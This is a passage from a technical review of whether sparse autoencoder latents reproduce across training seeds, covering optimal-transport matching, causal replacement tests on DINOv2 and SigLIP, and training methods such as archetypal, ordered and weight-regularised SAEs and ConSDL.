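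The result covers only five latents and one way of forming groups, so it doesn't rule out shared subspaces elsewhere. The SAEs were also far from sparse, with 256 active latents for 384 dimensions. The result does show that a latent can track something real without belonging to a group that recurs across runs, as expected if these were rare features that only some runs learn.

Delisle and Tan (2026) give a chance baseline for real language models in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. In the models they studied, a few very large values often put most of the activations' variance along a single direction, the first principal component. They selected the latents most aligned with this direction and compared the subspaces these latents spanned in different runs. The last column below shows how far the overlap got from chance towards a perfect score of 1.

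| Model | Dimensions | Latents in group | Overlap | Chance | Progress from chance to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 455 | 0.683 | 0.592 | 22% |
| Pythia 160M | 768 | 486 | 0.703 | 0.635 | 19% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 114 | 0.274 | 0.029 | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 935 | 0.601 | 0.311 | 42% |

All nine models tested scored above chance, but the groups contained matched latents as well as unmatched ones. In GPT-2, only about 65 of the 455 latents were of the kind that almost never recurs. If the others matched at the usual rate for that dictionary, about 180 would have a counterpart in another run. If those 180 directions coincided exactly and the rest were random, the overlap would be 0.68, almost the same as the measured figure. Individual matches could therefore account for most of the overlap, though they aren't exact and may leave a little of it unexplained.

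Delisle and Tan also describe how unmatched latents can share less than a plane. Let $v$ be the dominant direction, and suppose run A learns two latents at 60 degrees on either side of it. Activating both equally reconstructs $v$ because their sideways components cancel. Run B can do the same with two latents tilted in a different sideways direction. Every latent in A then has a cosine of at most 0.25 with every latent in B, and the two planes share only the line along $v$, so their overlap is 0.5. These latents reflect real structure in the activations only as a pair, since most of each latent's direction is arbitrary and varies between runs.

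### Does free rotation fit the other results?

Gerasimov and colleagues compared several SAE designs at layer 7 of GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of $k$.

| Design | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
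| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

L1 dictionaries have almost no unstable latents, while TopK's unstable share more than doubles as $k$ rises from 32 to 80, as the geometry of co-occurring features predicts. The table is also evidence against rare features as the main source of TopK's unstable latents here. If the dictionary were too small for all the rare features, L1 dictionaries of the same width should also have many unstable latents, unless the L1 penalty also changes which features are worth learning.

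Gerasimov and colleagues see a trade-off between stability and reconstruction because the L1 dictionaries explain less variance. But designs that reconstruct about equally well can differ in stability. JumpReLU with 93 active latents and TopK with 80 both explain 90.2% of the variance, but JumpReLU has a third as many unstable latents.

The unstable share levels off near 8% after 10 billion training tokens, which also fits free rotation, because more data of the same kind wouldn't favor one equally good solution over another. The layer affects the unstable share more than further training does. With dictionaries of this width, the share in GPT-2 fell from 22% at layer 4 to 8% at layer 7 and 3% at layer 10. Free rotation doesn't obviously predict this drop, but a preference for word fragments might, if the model represents spelling mainly in its early layers.

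Pooling latents from several runs into one dictionary can avoid most of the instability. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the latents from up to 96 runs, removed near-duplicates and built new SAEs of the original width. After about 2 million tokens of further training, an SAE that started from the most reproducible latents explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. It scored similarly on standard benchmarks, with slightly better explanations and slightly worse results on two tests of how cleanly latents separate concepts. An SAE built from the least reproducible latents did worse than one that started from random weights. Those latents evidently can't replace the stable ones, as one would expect if they all lie in one part of the space. Gerasimov and colleagues claim no trade-off only for this pooling method, which needs several finished runs.

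One of the two published abstracts argues that unstable latents reflect reproducible structure and aren't merely noise. The other, in Gerasimov and colleagues' conference listing, instead recommends stability as a "practical faithfulness filter", which would mean setting unstable latents aside.

A control with a randomly initialised GPT-2 supports the use of stability as a check. SAEs trained on its activations had few stable latents and many unstable ones, even though automatic explanations of the latents could still score highly. SAE training therefore doesn't produce high stability on every network. Gerasimov and colleagues don't report whether the unstable latents from the random network also gather in a shared region. If they do so as strongly as in the trained model, the overlap must come from the shape of the activations and not from anything GPT-2 has learned.

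## Can a group of latents in one run replace a single latent in another?

Subspace comparisons pool hundreds of latents, so they can't show whether any particular latent has a counterpart. If different runs group the same structure differently, several latents in one run should together be able to replace an unmatched latent in another.

One-to-one matching can't detect when a group of latents in one run replaces a single latent in another. Suppose run A has a single latent for animals, and run B divides its activity among four latents with the same direction, each active on a quarter of the animals. The four together reproduce A's latent exactly. But matching pairs A's latent with only one of them, at a cosine of 1, and pairs the other three with unrelated latents, so those three would seem to have no counterpart in A.

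### Moving energy between dictionaries

Suvorikova and colleagues replace one-to-one matching with optimal transport, the mathematics of moving material between places as efficiently as possible. One source can supply several destinations, and one destination can draw on several sources.

The material here is activation energy. If latent $j$ has activation $h_j$, its energy is the average of $h_j^2$, which is also the average squared length of what it adds to the reconstruction. Dividing by the dictionary's total gives each latent a share of the energy, $a_j$ in run A and $b_k$ in run B. Moving energy from latent $j$ to latent $k$ costs

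$$c_{jk}=2(1-\rho_{jk}),\qquad \rho_{jk}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[h_jh_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[h_j^2]\,\mathbb{E}[h_k^2]}}$$

where $\rho_{jk}$ is the activation cosine. The cost is 0 if the two activations are always proportional and 2 if the latents are never active together.

A transport plan is a table $P$ whose entry $P_{jk}$ is the energy moved from latent $j$ to latent $k$. Row $j$ must sum to $a_j$ and column $k$ to $b_k$, so the plan accounts for all the energy on both sides, and $P_{jk}/a_j$ is the fraction of latent $j$ assigned to latent $k$. The best plan minimises the total cost plus a penalty, with weight $\varepsilon$, that favours spreading the energy out and makes the plan quick to compute. The total cost measures how much the two dictionaries disagree.

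Absorption provides a small example. Suppose a quarter of animals are dogs, and "animal" and "dog" are equally strong. Run A has a latent for each. In run B, the dog latent has absorbed "animal", so the animal latent is silent on dogs. Without the spreading penalty, the best plan is:

| | B: animal, silent on dogs (60% of energy) | B: merged dog latent (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| A: animal (80% of energy) | 60% | 20% |
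| A: dog (20%) | 0% | 20% |

The plan sends a quarter of the energy of A's animal latent to B's merged latent, and this quarter is exactly the part that B's dog latent absorbed. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the plan recovers the absorbed fraction whenever the model contains only these latents and $\varepsilon$ approaches zero. The result depends on the cost used. They construct a case in which the cost is based on the latents' effects on the model's output, and there the minimum-cost plan moves the energy differently, so the fraction no longer measures absorption.

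### A perfect split still counts as disagreement

Suvorikova and colleagues show that when a latent splits, its activation cosine with a part that holds a share $s$ of its energy is $\sqrt{s}$. If it splits into four equal parts, the cosine with each is 0.5, even though all the directions are identical. The plan correctly sends a quarter of the latent's energy to each part, but no other plan is possible with only one source and four destinations.

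The cost of this plan is $2(1-0.5)=1$, half the maximum, even though the four parts add up to the original latent. This is because transport costs compare latents in pairs and never add the parts together. The plan and its cost would be the same if run B instead had four identical latents, each with an activation cosine of 0.5 with A's latent, but then no weighted sum of the four could remove more than a quarter of the original latent's energy. Optimal transport can therefore help find candidate groups, but a separate test is needed to show that a group can replace a latent.

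The spreading penalty also makes every entry of the plan positive, so some energy always goes to unrelated latents, and even an SAE compared with itself has a nonzero cost. Suvorikova and colleagues bound the energy that can leak between unrelated groups. For 1,000 concepts, each split into four equal parts, the upper bound at $\varepsilon=0.1$ is 69%. Actual leakage may be far smaller, but a latent whose energy goes to several counterparts hasn't necessarily been split.

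The fractions also need careful interpretation. For the two "mom, dad, my" latents from earlier, the figures at $\varepsilon=0.1$ were 98.75% and 54.76%. The second figure mostly reflects the ratio of their energies, because the weaker latent couldn't have supplied more than about 55% of the stronger one however well they corresponded. The dog example shows the same pattern, since all of A's dog latent goes to the merged latent and makes up half of it. The pair could therefore also be a case of absorption.

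### Low-energy latents carry much of the disagreement

To find where dictionaries disagree, Suvorikova and colleagues trained five SAEs at each of two widths on GPT-2, Pythia 160M and a small model trained on children's stories. They ranked the latents by energy on one set of documents and measured transport costs on another.

The strongest latents, which held half of the energy, accounted for 16% to 29% of the cost, while the weakest, which held 10% of the energy, accounted for 28% to 40%. The cost weights each latent by its energy, so the weak latents' large share isn't merely due to their number. Their cost per unit of energy is roughly three to four times the average. A latent can have low energy because it is rarely active or because its activations are small, so this result fits the earlier finding that rare latents match worst.

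The amount of disagreement also depends on the text. In an even smaller story model, disagreement between the same trained SAEs was about 2.6% higher on stories about families than on stories about animals. Most of this difference came from changes in how much energy each latent had. The effect didn't appear consistently in the larger models, but any disagreement figure still applies only to the kind of text it was measured on.

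### Same direction, different effect

Two latents can be similar in their directions, their activations or their effects on the model's output, and they can be similar in one of these ways but not another. For example, one latent might represent weak occurrences of a concept and another strong occurrences, so that they share a direction but are never active together. Their decoder cosine would be 1 and their activation cosine would be 0.

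To compare effects, one can remove each latent's contribution and see how the output changes. If the changes are small and the later layers act as a fixed linear map $J$, Suvorikova and colleagues show that

$$\text{causal similarity}=\rho_{jk}\cdot\cos(Jd_j,\,Jd_k)$$

where $d_j$ and $d_k$ are the decoder directions. In this approximation, causal similarity can't exceed the activation cosine, so each part of an equal four-way split scores at most 0.5.

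The map $J$ can also change the angle between directions. If later layers remove the difference between two perpendicular directions, their latents can have identical effects. Conversely, two directions with a cosine of 0.98 can have opposite effects if later layers remove the component they share and keep only their small difference.

Training may also improve these kinds of agreement at different rates. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that longer training brought decoder directions from different seeds closer together, while measures based on activations and function improved more slowly.

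### Replacing latents in image models

Li's test, mentioned at the start, directly compares the effects of matched latents. The two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, divide an image into patches and represent each patch with a vector. In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs from different seeds and sampled 128 latents from each SAE. One-to-one matching paired each sampled latent with one latent in each of the other four SAEs, giving 2,560 pairs per setting.

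If removing a latent from every patch changes the model's output by $\delta$, and removing its partner instead changes it by $\delta'$, the error is

$$e=\frac{\sum\lVert\delta'-\delta\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert\delta\rVert^2}$$

summed over 500 images that Li hadn't used to train the SAEs. A pair passed if $e\le0.25$. The two changes therefore need a cosine of at least 0.87, whatever their relative size.

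| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents in each SAE | 6,144 | 6,144 | 3,072 |
| Active latents per patch | 552 | 223 | 76 |
| Strong matches | 512 | 1,338 | 2,016 |
| Weak matches | 2,048 | 1,222 | 544 |
| Pairs that passed | 304 (12%) | 1,057 (41%) | 1,790 (70%) |

A match is strong here if the encoder and decoder cosines are both above 0.7. Every pair that passed was a strong match, but many strong matches failed, including 208 of the 512 at DINOv2 layer 6.

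Control pairs almost never passed. Li matched the sampled latents to SAEs whose decoder directions had stayed random throughout training, and none of the 3,200 pairs in any setting passed. When he matched them to SAEs trained on random data with the same covariance as the real activations, one of 5,120 pairs passed across the two settings he tested. None of 4,608 pairs passed when he shuffled the partners among trained latents. He also gave each latent in a copied SAE the encoder weights of another latent but left its direction unchanged. All 640 of these pairs failed, so pointing the same way is not enough to pass the test.

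Changing the tolerance had a modest effect on the pass rate. At DINOv2 layer 11, tightening it from 0.25 to 0.1 lowered the rate from 70% to 61%, and loosening it to 0.5 raised the rate to 75%. The results were similar on 500 new images.

Li found a cheaper way to predict the outcome, which compares what the two latents add at the layer where the SAE operates. This error is

$$1+r^2-2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the activation cosine and $r$ is the ratio of their overall activation strengths. Applying the same 0.25 threshold to this error gave the wrong prediction for only 23 to 34 pairs per setting, compared with 57 to 86 for the rule based on encoder and decoder cosines. At DINOv2 layer 6, running the later layers took about a hundred times as long. But one pair consistently looked interchangeable at the layer and had clearly different effects at the output, even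 on a third set of images.

The one-to-one test can't determine whether a latent has been split, because a part passes by itself only if it has at least three-quarters of the original latent's energy. One part of an equal four-way split has $c=1$ and $\rho=0.5$, so the formula gives an error of at least 0.75 and the part fails.

### When every latent in the other run can help

Li therefore tried replacing each latent with several latents from the other run. One method added latents one at a time, up to eight, each at its normal strength, and at each step chose the one that most reduced the error at the layer. The other used ridge regression to give every latent in the second SAE a positive or negative weight, so that together they best reproduced the original latent's contribution. Li fitted both on 500 separate images, then scored them with the same output test.

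| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single partner | 304 | 1,057 | 1,790 |
| Up to eight latents | 304 | 1,058 | 1,795 |
| Weighted sum of all latents | 345 | 1,104 | 1,852 |

Groups of up to eight latents gave almost no improvement over the single partner. The weighted sum helped a little more, but mostly for latents that already had a strong match. The three settings had 2,048, 1,222 and 544 weakly matched latents, and the weighted sum passed for at most 11 of them in any setting. So when a latent had no close counterpart, combining latents from the whole of the other dictionary almost never reproduced its effect.

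This result counts against the idea that runs usually disagree because they group the same structure differently. Gerasimov and colleagues argue that unstable latents reflect structure in a shared subspace that each run divides up in its own way. If run B had simply split a latent from run A, or spread its contribution over several latents in steady proportions, the weighted sum should have found the combination.

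Overfitting is unlikely to explain the failures. Li fitted at most 6,144 weights using 500 images, which contain about 128,000 DINOv2 patch vectors with hundreds of entries each. A latent active on only a few of those images could still be hard to fit. Li fitted the sums at the layer and scored them at the output, but layer and output errors agreed closely, which suggests that this difference mattered little.

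### Which regroupings would a weighted sum miss?

The weighted sum has one important restriction: each latent's weight must be the same on every patch. Some runs can divide exactly the same structure differently and still fail this test. The errors below follow from simple geometry, for cases in which the two groups of latents add up to exactly the same total:

| How the runs divide the structure | Latent to replace | Smallest error |
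|---|---|---|
| A has one latent. B has four parts with the same direction. | A's latent | 0% |
| Two features always occur together. A's directions are at 20 and 70 degrees, B's at −30 and 120. | A's latent at 20 degrees | 6% |
| A has latents for "animal" and for each kind of animal. B has only merged latents, such as "animal and dog". | A's animal latent | 50% |
| Both runs use two latents per axis for a four-dimensional feature, but B's axes are rotated so that every cosine has size 0.5. | Any latent in A | 62% |

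The calculation for the co-occurring features uses strengths that vary independently between 1 and 2, as in the earlier example. For the four-dimensional feature, the points are spread evenly in all directions. In the animal example, the general and specific features are equally strong.

The merged latents fail because they each add extra information. Using B's dog latent to reproduce "animal" also adds "dog", and no latent in B can cancel it. The best option is to use each merged latent at half strength, which removes only half of the error. In the rotated four-dimensional case, B's latents can reconstruct any point in the space, but reproducing one of A's latents would require changing their weights from point to point.

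Li's result is therefore good evidence that neither clean splits nor rotated pairs of co-occurring features are the main source of weak matches in these SAEs. It is much weaker evidence against absorption or rotated bases for multidimensional features. The regrouping claim is about whole groups of latents, and a strict test of single latents can fail even when the groups are equivalent.

The small training set also limits how far the result generalises. Li trained the SAEs on only 4,000 images, or about a million DINOv2 vectors, and each run went through them roughly 80 times. Language-model SAEs are usually trained on hundreds of millions or billions of different tokens. Some of Li's latents may therefore reflect quirks of those particular images. The SAEs still reconstructed vectors from new images fairly well, leaving 4.5% to 10.5% of the variance unexplained.

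They were also dense. At DINOv2 layer 6, 552 latents were active on a typical patch, although the activations have only 768 dimensions. This setting had the most weak matches, and so many active latents can divide up the same activation in many ways. The three settings don't isolate the effect of density, since they also differ in layer, model or width. Li's preliminary experiments offer a closer comparison. At DINOv2 layer 11, halving the dictionary from 6,144 to 3,072 latents raised the pass rate from 41% to 70%.

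The weak matches may also be a different population from Gerasimov and colleagues' unstable latents. Li classified a match by comparing two runs, whereas an unstable latent had to be missing from nearly all of 95 other runs. Gerasimov and colleagues also studied TopK SAEs on a language model. L1 SAEs, the type Li used, had almost no unstable latents on that model. Repeating the weighted-sum test on GPT-2's unstable latents would show much more directly whether those latents can be rebuilt from another run.

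### Do effects stay stable when the latents don't?

A different argument for shared structure comes from small networks trained to solve physics equations. In *PhysSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) studied networks that take a position and a time as input and predict a physical quantity, such as temperature. They examined three networks for each of six equations, and three SAEs for each network.

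The SAEs, each with 512 latents for 128 dimensions, matched very poorly across seeds. The mean matched cosine was about 0.35, compared with roughly 0.25 for random directions, and only 1% to 2% of latents had a match above 0.7.

Patil and colleagues then looked for latents whose activity followed a known physical quantity, such as the height of a moving wave. They removed each latent's contribution and measured what share of the equation's space and time range contained 80% of the resulting change, with a smaller share meaning a more localised effect. The share averaged 32% for SAE latents and 59% for principal components. They report that this localisation was stable even though the latents weren't, and conclude that it is a property of the network rather than of one particular SAE.

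The experiment doesn't show that localisation is stable across SAEs trained on the same network. It used only one of the three SAEs trained on each network to measure localisation, so the reported stability is across different networks. Testing stability across SAEs would require repeating the measurement with the other two. The figures are also less stable than the text suggests. The text gives a standard deviation below 0.05 for four of the six equations, but the table it cites lists spreads from 0.11 to 0.33.

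The comparison with other latents from the same SAE also shows no clear advantage. The chosen latents' localisation scores differed by an average of only 0.03 from those of latents with similar average activation. The paper is inconsistent about whether a positive difference is good or bad, so it is unclear whether the chosen latents did slightly better or slightly worse.

The effects might be localised for a simpler reason. The last layer of these networks is linear, so removing a latent changes the output in exact proportion to its activation, and a map of the effect just shows where the latent is active. A sparsity penalty favours latents that are active in limited regions, whether or not different runs find the same latents. The networks' activations also depend on only two inputs, position and time, so they lie on a surface that 512 latents could tile in many ways.

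Stable scores for a whole dictionary can be misleading in other experiments too. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained SAEs with versions whose directions or activation patterns were restricted to random values. On a causal editing test, the random versions scored 0.73 and the fully trained SAEs scored 0.72. Two runs could therefore get similar scores on such a test without learning any of the same features. Li's comparison is stricter because a particular latent and its replacement must change the output in the same way, and no latent with a random decoder direction met this requirement.

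### Matching groups with groups

To handle the cases that a weighted sum misses, one would compare whole groups of latents. One would first group the latents within each run, for example by joint activity, as Bhalla and colleagues do with their Ising model. One would then find corresponding groups in another run, remove each group as a whole, and compare the effects. Large groups can have similar effects by chance, so randomly chosen groups of the same size would provide a baseline.

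Methods for finding such groups exist, but researchers haven't yet tested them much on SAEs that differ only in their seed. Liu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Many-to-Many Matching via Sparsity Controlled Optimal Transport*, point out that existing transport methods either can't match several points with several others or need careful tuning of the penalty that spreads out the matches. Their method limits how many partners each point can have and encourages each point to reach that limit. Applying it to SAEs would mean choosing the limit without knowing how many latents each run had split a concept into.

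*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) uses optimal transport differently. It represents each latent by the activation vectors on which it is most active, weighted by how active it is, and measures how far one latent's weighted vectors must move to match another's. It then uses this distance to group latents with similar meanings into "supernodes". Two latents that are never active on the same token can still be close if they are active in similar contexts, so the distance might reveal parts of a split that an activation cosine would miss.

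Cao and colleagues used the method to compare latents from different layers of a model, not from different seeds. A small distance would also only show that two latents respond to similar contexts. To find out whether one group can replace another, researchers would still have to remove each group and compare the effects on the output.

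## If a change in training restores agreement, was the method at fault?

Researchers can change how they train SAEs and see whether the runs then agree. If they do, it is fair to blame the old method when the activations contained information that it failed to use and the new one uses. But a change can also produce agreement by adding a preference, so that every run settles on the same one of several equally good descriptions. The crudest example is giving every run the same random seed, which makes the dictionaries match perfectly but reveals nothing about the model.

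Reconstruction error only partly separates these cases. If the new dictionaries reconstruct the activations better with the same number of active latents, the old training had missed a better solution. If they do equally well, the change may only have led training to favor one of several equally good solutions. A lower error also doesn't guarantee more accurate directions, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's SAEs with too low an L0 reconstructed their data better than the true dictionary did. Each remedy therefore needs evidence of accuracy that doesn't depend on agreement, such as a known synthetic dictionary, labels not used in training, or a causal test.

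### Starting every run from the same place

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, tie the decoder directions to the data. They first use k-means clustering to reduce the training activations to a fixed set of 32,000 cluster centres, $C$. The dictionary is then

$$D=WC+\Lambda$$

where each row of $W$ contains non-negative weights that sum to 1, so $WC$ consists of weighted averages of cluster centres. The term $\Lambda$ lets each direction depart slightly from its average. Training adjusts $W$ and $\Lambda$ but leaves $C$ alone.

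On the image model DINOv2, the mean matched cosine between runs was 0.54 for TopK SAEs and 0.93 for this design. Taken at face value, that is a large gain in agreement with almost no loss in explained variance, which fell from 89.5% to 89.3%.

However, the runs all started from the same cluster centres. Brzozowski and Chung tested how much of the agreement came from this shared start. They trained pairs of SAEs on DINOv2 activations for pictures of rabbits and on activations from one layer of Pythia 160M. Distance in the table is 1 minus the mean matched cosine, so lower means closer agreement.

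| Design | DINOv2: distance | Explained variance | Pythia: distance | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 57.3% | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 54.2% | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |

Ordinary TopK SAEs that started from the cluster centres agreed better across runs than archetypal SAEs did, even though their directions were unconstrained. Training made the archetypal runs agree less than they had at the start.

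In a separate test on Pythia, Brzozowski and Chung gave the archetypal runs different random weights $W$. The average distance from each latent to its nearest counterpart fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens. For ordinary TopK runs it fell to 0.17, so the constraint seems to have slowed convergence. They use "stability" for agreement at the end of training and "stabilisation" for runs that start apart and come together. Only stabilisation is evidence that the data determine the dictionary.

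The offset in the activations inflates cosines, so it may also have raised the reported agreement. Fel and colleagues report standardising the activations, which would remove the offset, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code. Brzozowski and Chung subtract the mean first in their own tests, so the effect of the shared start doesn't depend on the offset. Those tests were small, though, covering one class of image and one language-model layer, with no search over settings.

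In the DINOv2 results, the shared start made ordinary TopK SAEs agree far more closely across runs but left explained variance almost unchanged. If the random starts had merely trapped training in poor solutions, a start that removed most of the disagreement should have improved the fit. It seems more likely that there are several optima that fit almost equally well, and that the shared start determines which of them training reaches.

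Fel and colleagues tested in two ways whether archetypal dictionaries are more accurate. They first made images by combining four objects from a set of 9 to 20, then measured how well the best single latent detected each object. On DINOv2, accuracy was 81% for TopK and 94% for the relaxed archetypal design. The 81% is a poor result, because always answering "absent" would score between 56% and 80%, depending on the size of the set. They then compared the dictionary with the directions that an image classifier uses to recognise its classes. With 32,000 latents on a vision transformer, the average best alignment rose from 0.29 to as much as 0.50.

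These are real gains on measures unrelated to agreement. But neither test included an ordinary SAE initialized from the same cluster centres, so the initialization may explain these gains too. That seems especially likely in the classifier test, because images of one class tend to cluster along that class's direction.

### Putting the latents in order

Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, build on Matryoshka SAEs, a nested design whose first latents have to reconstruct the activation on their own as well as together with the rest. A Matryoshka SAE does this for a handful of group sizes. The ordered version does it for every possible cut-off $\ell$, minimising

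$$\sum_{\ell}p_\ell\,\lVert x-D_{1:\ell}\,z_{1:\ell}\rVert^2$$

where $D_{1:\ell}$ and $z_{1:\ell}$ are the first $\ell$ directions and their activations, and $p_\ell$ is the weight on that cut-off. Position now matters, and the most useful latents should come first.

Wang and colleagues state a theorem that the best solution recovers the true features in order of frequency, provided that the true dictionary is already unique up to reordering. The theorem wouldn't explain better matching, since one-to-one matching already ignores order, and it can't hold in general. Suppose two perpendicular features sometimes occur together. Turning the first direction slightly towards the second improves the reconstruction from the first latent alone in proportion to the angle, while the error in the full reconstruction grows only with the square of the angle. The dictionary with the lowest loss therefore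 mixes the features a little, much as in feature hedging. When several dictionaries tie, the ordering acts as a preference among them. Wang and colleagues say that it effectively selects a canonical basis, and that a badly chosen order could suppress equally valid alternatives.

The method did very well in one synthetic test, with 100 features in 80 dimensions and five active at a time:

| | Cosine between runs | Cosine with the truth | Reconstruction error |
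|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.026 |
| Ordered SAE | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.007 |

The ordinary SAEs resembled each other more than they resembled the true dictionary, so some of what they agreed on was wrong. Their higher error also shows that training had missed a much better solution. The old method was at fault in this test. But in a second synthetic test, with 32 features in 16 dimensions, the ordered SAEs recovered the true dictionary about as well as TopK did (roughly 0.9 when features were almost equally common), with higher error.

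On Gemma-2-2B, with 4,096 latents, ordered SAEs from different runs agreed less on average than Matryoshka SAEs did, and only the latents early in the order agreed more. The ordered SAEs' reconstruction was slightly worse, so the researchers compared checkpoints with similar losses. They ran no tests with labels or interventions on real models.

One of Wang and colleagues' results has the same problem as archetypal stability. Ordered SAEs trained on two different text collections matched at about 0.8 on Pythia 70M when they started from the same weights. Wang and colleagues think they matched because the later latents barely move during training.

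### Penalising large weights

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) increases agreement between training runs with an L2 penalty, which adds the squared encoder and decoder weights to the loss. Standard training fixes the length of each decoder direction, so in practice the penalty shrinks only the encoder. In TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia 70M, it raised the fraction of live latents strictly shared across three seeds from under 2% to about 35%.

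The penalty also killed about 90% of the latents. At $k=40$, only 1,699 survived, and the 35% that were shared come to roughly 600. Without the penalty, the shared 2% of the full dictionary would be about 330. The number of shared latents therefore rose much less than the percentage did, perhaps only doubling. Most of the percentage's rise came from removing unshared latents, which fell from about 16,000 to 1,100.

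Agreement without the penalty was also strangely low. Fewer than 10% of the unpenalised latents had a match, even under a looser rule that ignores the encoder. Lim and colleagues found 64% stable at $k=64$ on almost the same model, with half as many latents and no weight penalty. The unpenalised SAEs may have been undertrained or far too wide. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty works largely by choosing a more suitable dictionary size, but they didn't train an ordinary SAE with 1,700 latents to check.

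A causal test added a latent's direction to the model's activations during generation and used GPT-5.1 to check whether the text had moved towards the concept in the latent's explanation. The success rate was 6.3% for unpenalised latents and 13.0% for penalised ones. However, the test left out 115 of the 300 penalised latents because they had no valid explanation, while all 300 unpenalised latents had one. Counting the missing latents as failures would lower the penalised rate to 8.0%, and the remaining difference could easily be chance. The penalised latents that have explanations may well be better for steering, but this isn't good evidence that the penalised dictionary as a whole is more accurate.

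Jedryszek and Crook also describe Mutual Feature Regularization, which trains several SAEs in parallel and encourages them to learn similar features. Agreement between these SAEs is very weak evidence about the model, because the training objective directly rewards agreement.

### Using the same latent on every input

In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) want an SAE to represent a concept with the same latent on every input. This "consistency" is between inputs within one run, not between runs. Their method should increase agreement between runs only to the extent that splitting and absorption cause the disagreement.

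For each latent $i$, the method finds the latent $j$ with the most similar decoder direction and adds a penalty proportional to

$$\rho_{ij}^2\,\bigl(\lVert z_i\rVert+\lVert z_j\rVert\bigr)$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is their cosine (or zero if that is negative) and $\lVert z_i\rVert$ is the square root of latent $i$'s summed squared activations over a batch of inputs.

Suppose a batch contains 100 animals, 25 of them dogs, and the "animal" and "dog" features are perpendicular and equally strong. With a separate latent for each, the total activation is 125. If the dog latent absorbs "animal", the total falls to about 110, so an L1 penalty favours absorption. But the sum of the two batch norms rises from $10+5=15$ to about $8.7+7.1=15.7$. The cosine factor strengthens this opposite effect because it rises from zero for the separate latents to 0.71 after absorption.

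On Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents, the penalty cut the absorption score of a BatchTopK SAE from 0.19 to 0.07 without harming reconstruction. The absorption test relies on known first letters, so the lower score is independent evidence that the general latents became more accurate. Jin and colleagues trained with five seeds and got similar scores for each, but different sets of latents can produce similar scores. Matching the latents across such runs, with and without the penalty, would show whether agreement rises as absorption falls.

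### Computing better codes

A standard encoder computes each code in one step, and errors in the codes then affect how the dictionary changes. Choi and colleagues remove the encoder. Their method, ConSDL, holds the dictionary fixed and searches for the best code for each input separately:

$$\min_{z\ge0}\;\tfrac12\lVert x-Dz-b\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

Here $b$ is the decoder bias. The L1 penalty makes activations too small, so a second step refits the selected latents without it. Training updates the dictionary only after this refit, with an extra penalty on latents that are active together and point in similar directions.

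Synthetic data with known features show why this might help. With 3,072 features in 768 dimensions, a ReLU SAE learned almost the right directions (mean cosine 0.98), but its activations correlated at only 0.83 with the true ones. Keeping that dictionary and searching for better codes raised the correlation to 0.98. With 9,216 features, a TopK SAE learned directions with a mean cosine of only 0.23, and searching for better codes afterwards made no difference, so the search has to take place during training. ConSDL recovered both the dictionary and the codes almost perfectly in all 16 synthetic settings, including some with 12,288 features and very uneven frequencies. This is the clearest case of a method at fault, because the data did determine the dictionary.

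The gains are smaller on real activations than on synthetic data. Across two vision and two language models, ConSDL reached a mean matched cosine of 0.84 and a correlation of 0.78 between matched activations. These are 18% and 36% better than the average of six other designs, but only 2% and 13% better than the strongest competitor on each measure. ConSDL's reconstruction was about as good as the other designs'. At the largest width on Pythia 160M, it took ten times as long to train as TopK and 22 times as long to run. Some of its synthetic gain did carry over to real activations, while the gain from Nelson and colleagues' five-step encoder did not.

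The refitting step was essential on Pythia. Without it, the matched cosine fell from 0.81 to 0.30, explained variance fell from 93% to 72%, and more than 8,000 latents died. When agreement and fit both fall like this, training has clearly failed.

Tests with labels don't show that ConSDL's dictionaries are more accurate than ordinary ones on real models. Choi and colleagues trained classifiers on the one or five latents that best separated each class, using six image datasets and 113 text tasks. Higher scores are better:

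| | ConSDL, one latent | TopK, one latent | ConSDL, five latents | TopK, five latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| DINOv2 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

ConSDL is clearly ahead with one latent on CLIP and slightly behind in several other cases. Part of its higher agreement may come from the L1 penalty it still uses to choose the active latents, since such a penalty can make runs agree on the wrong directions.

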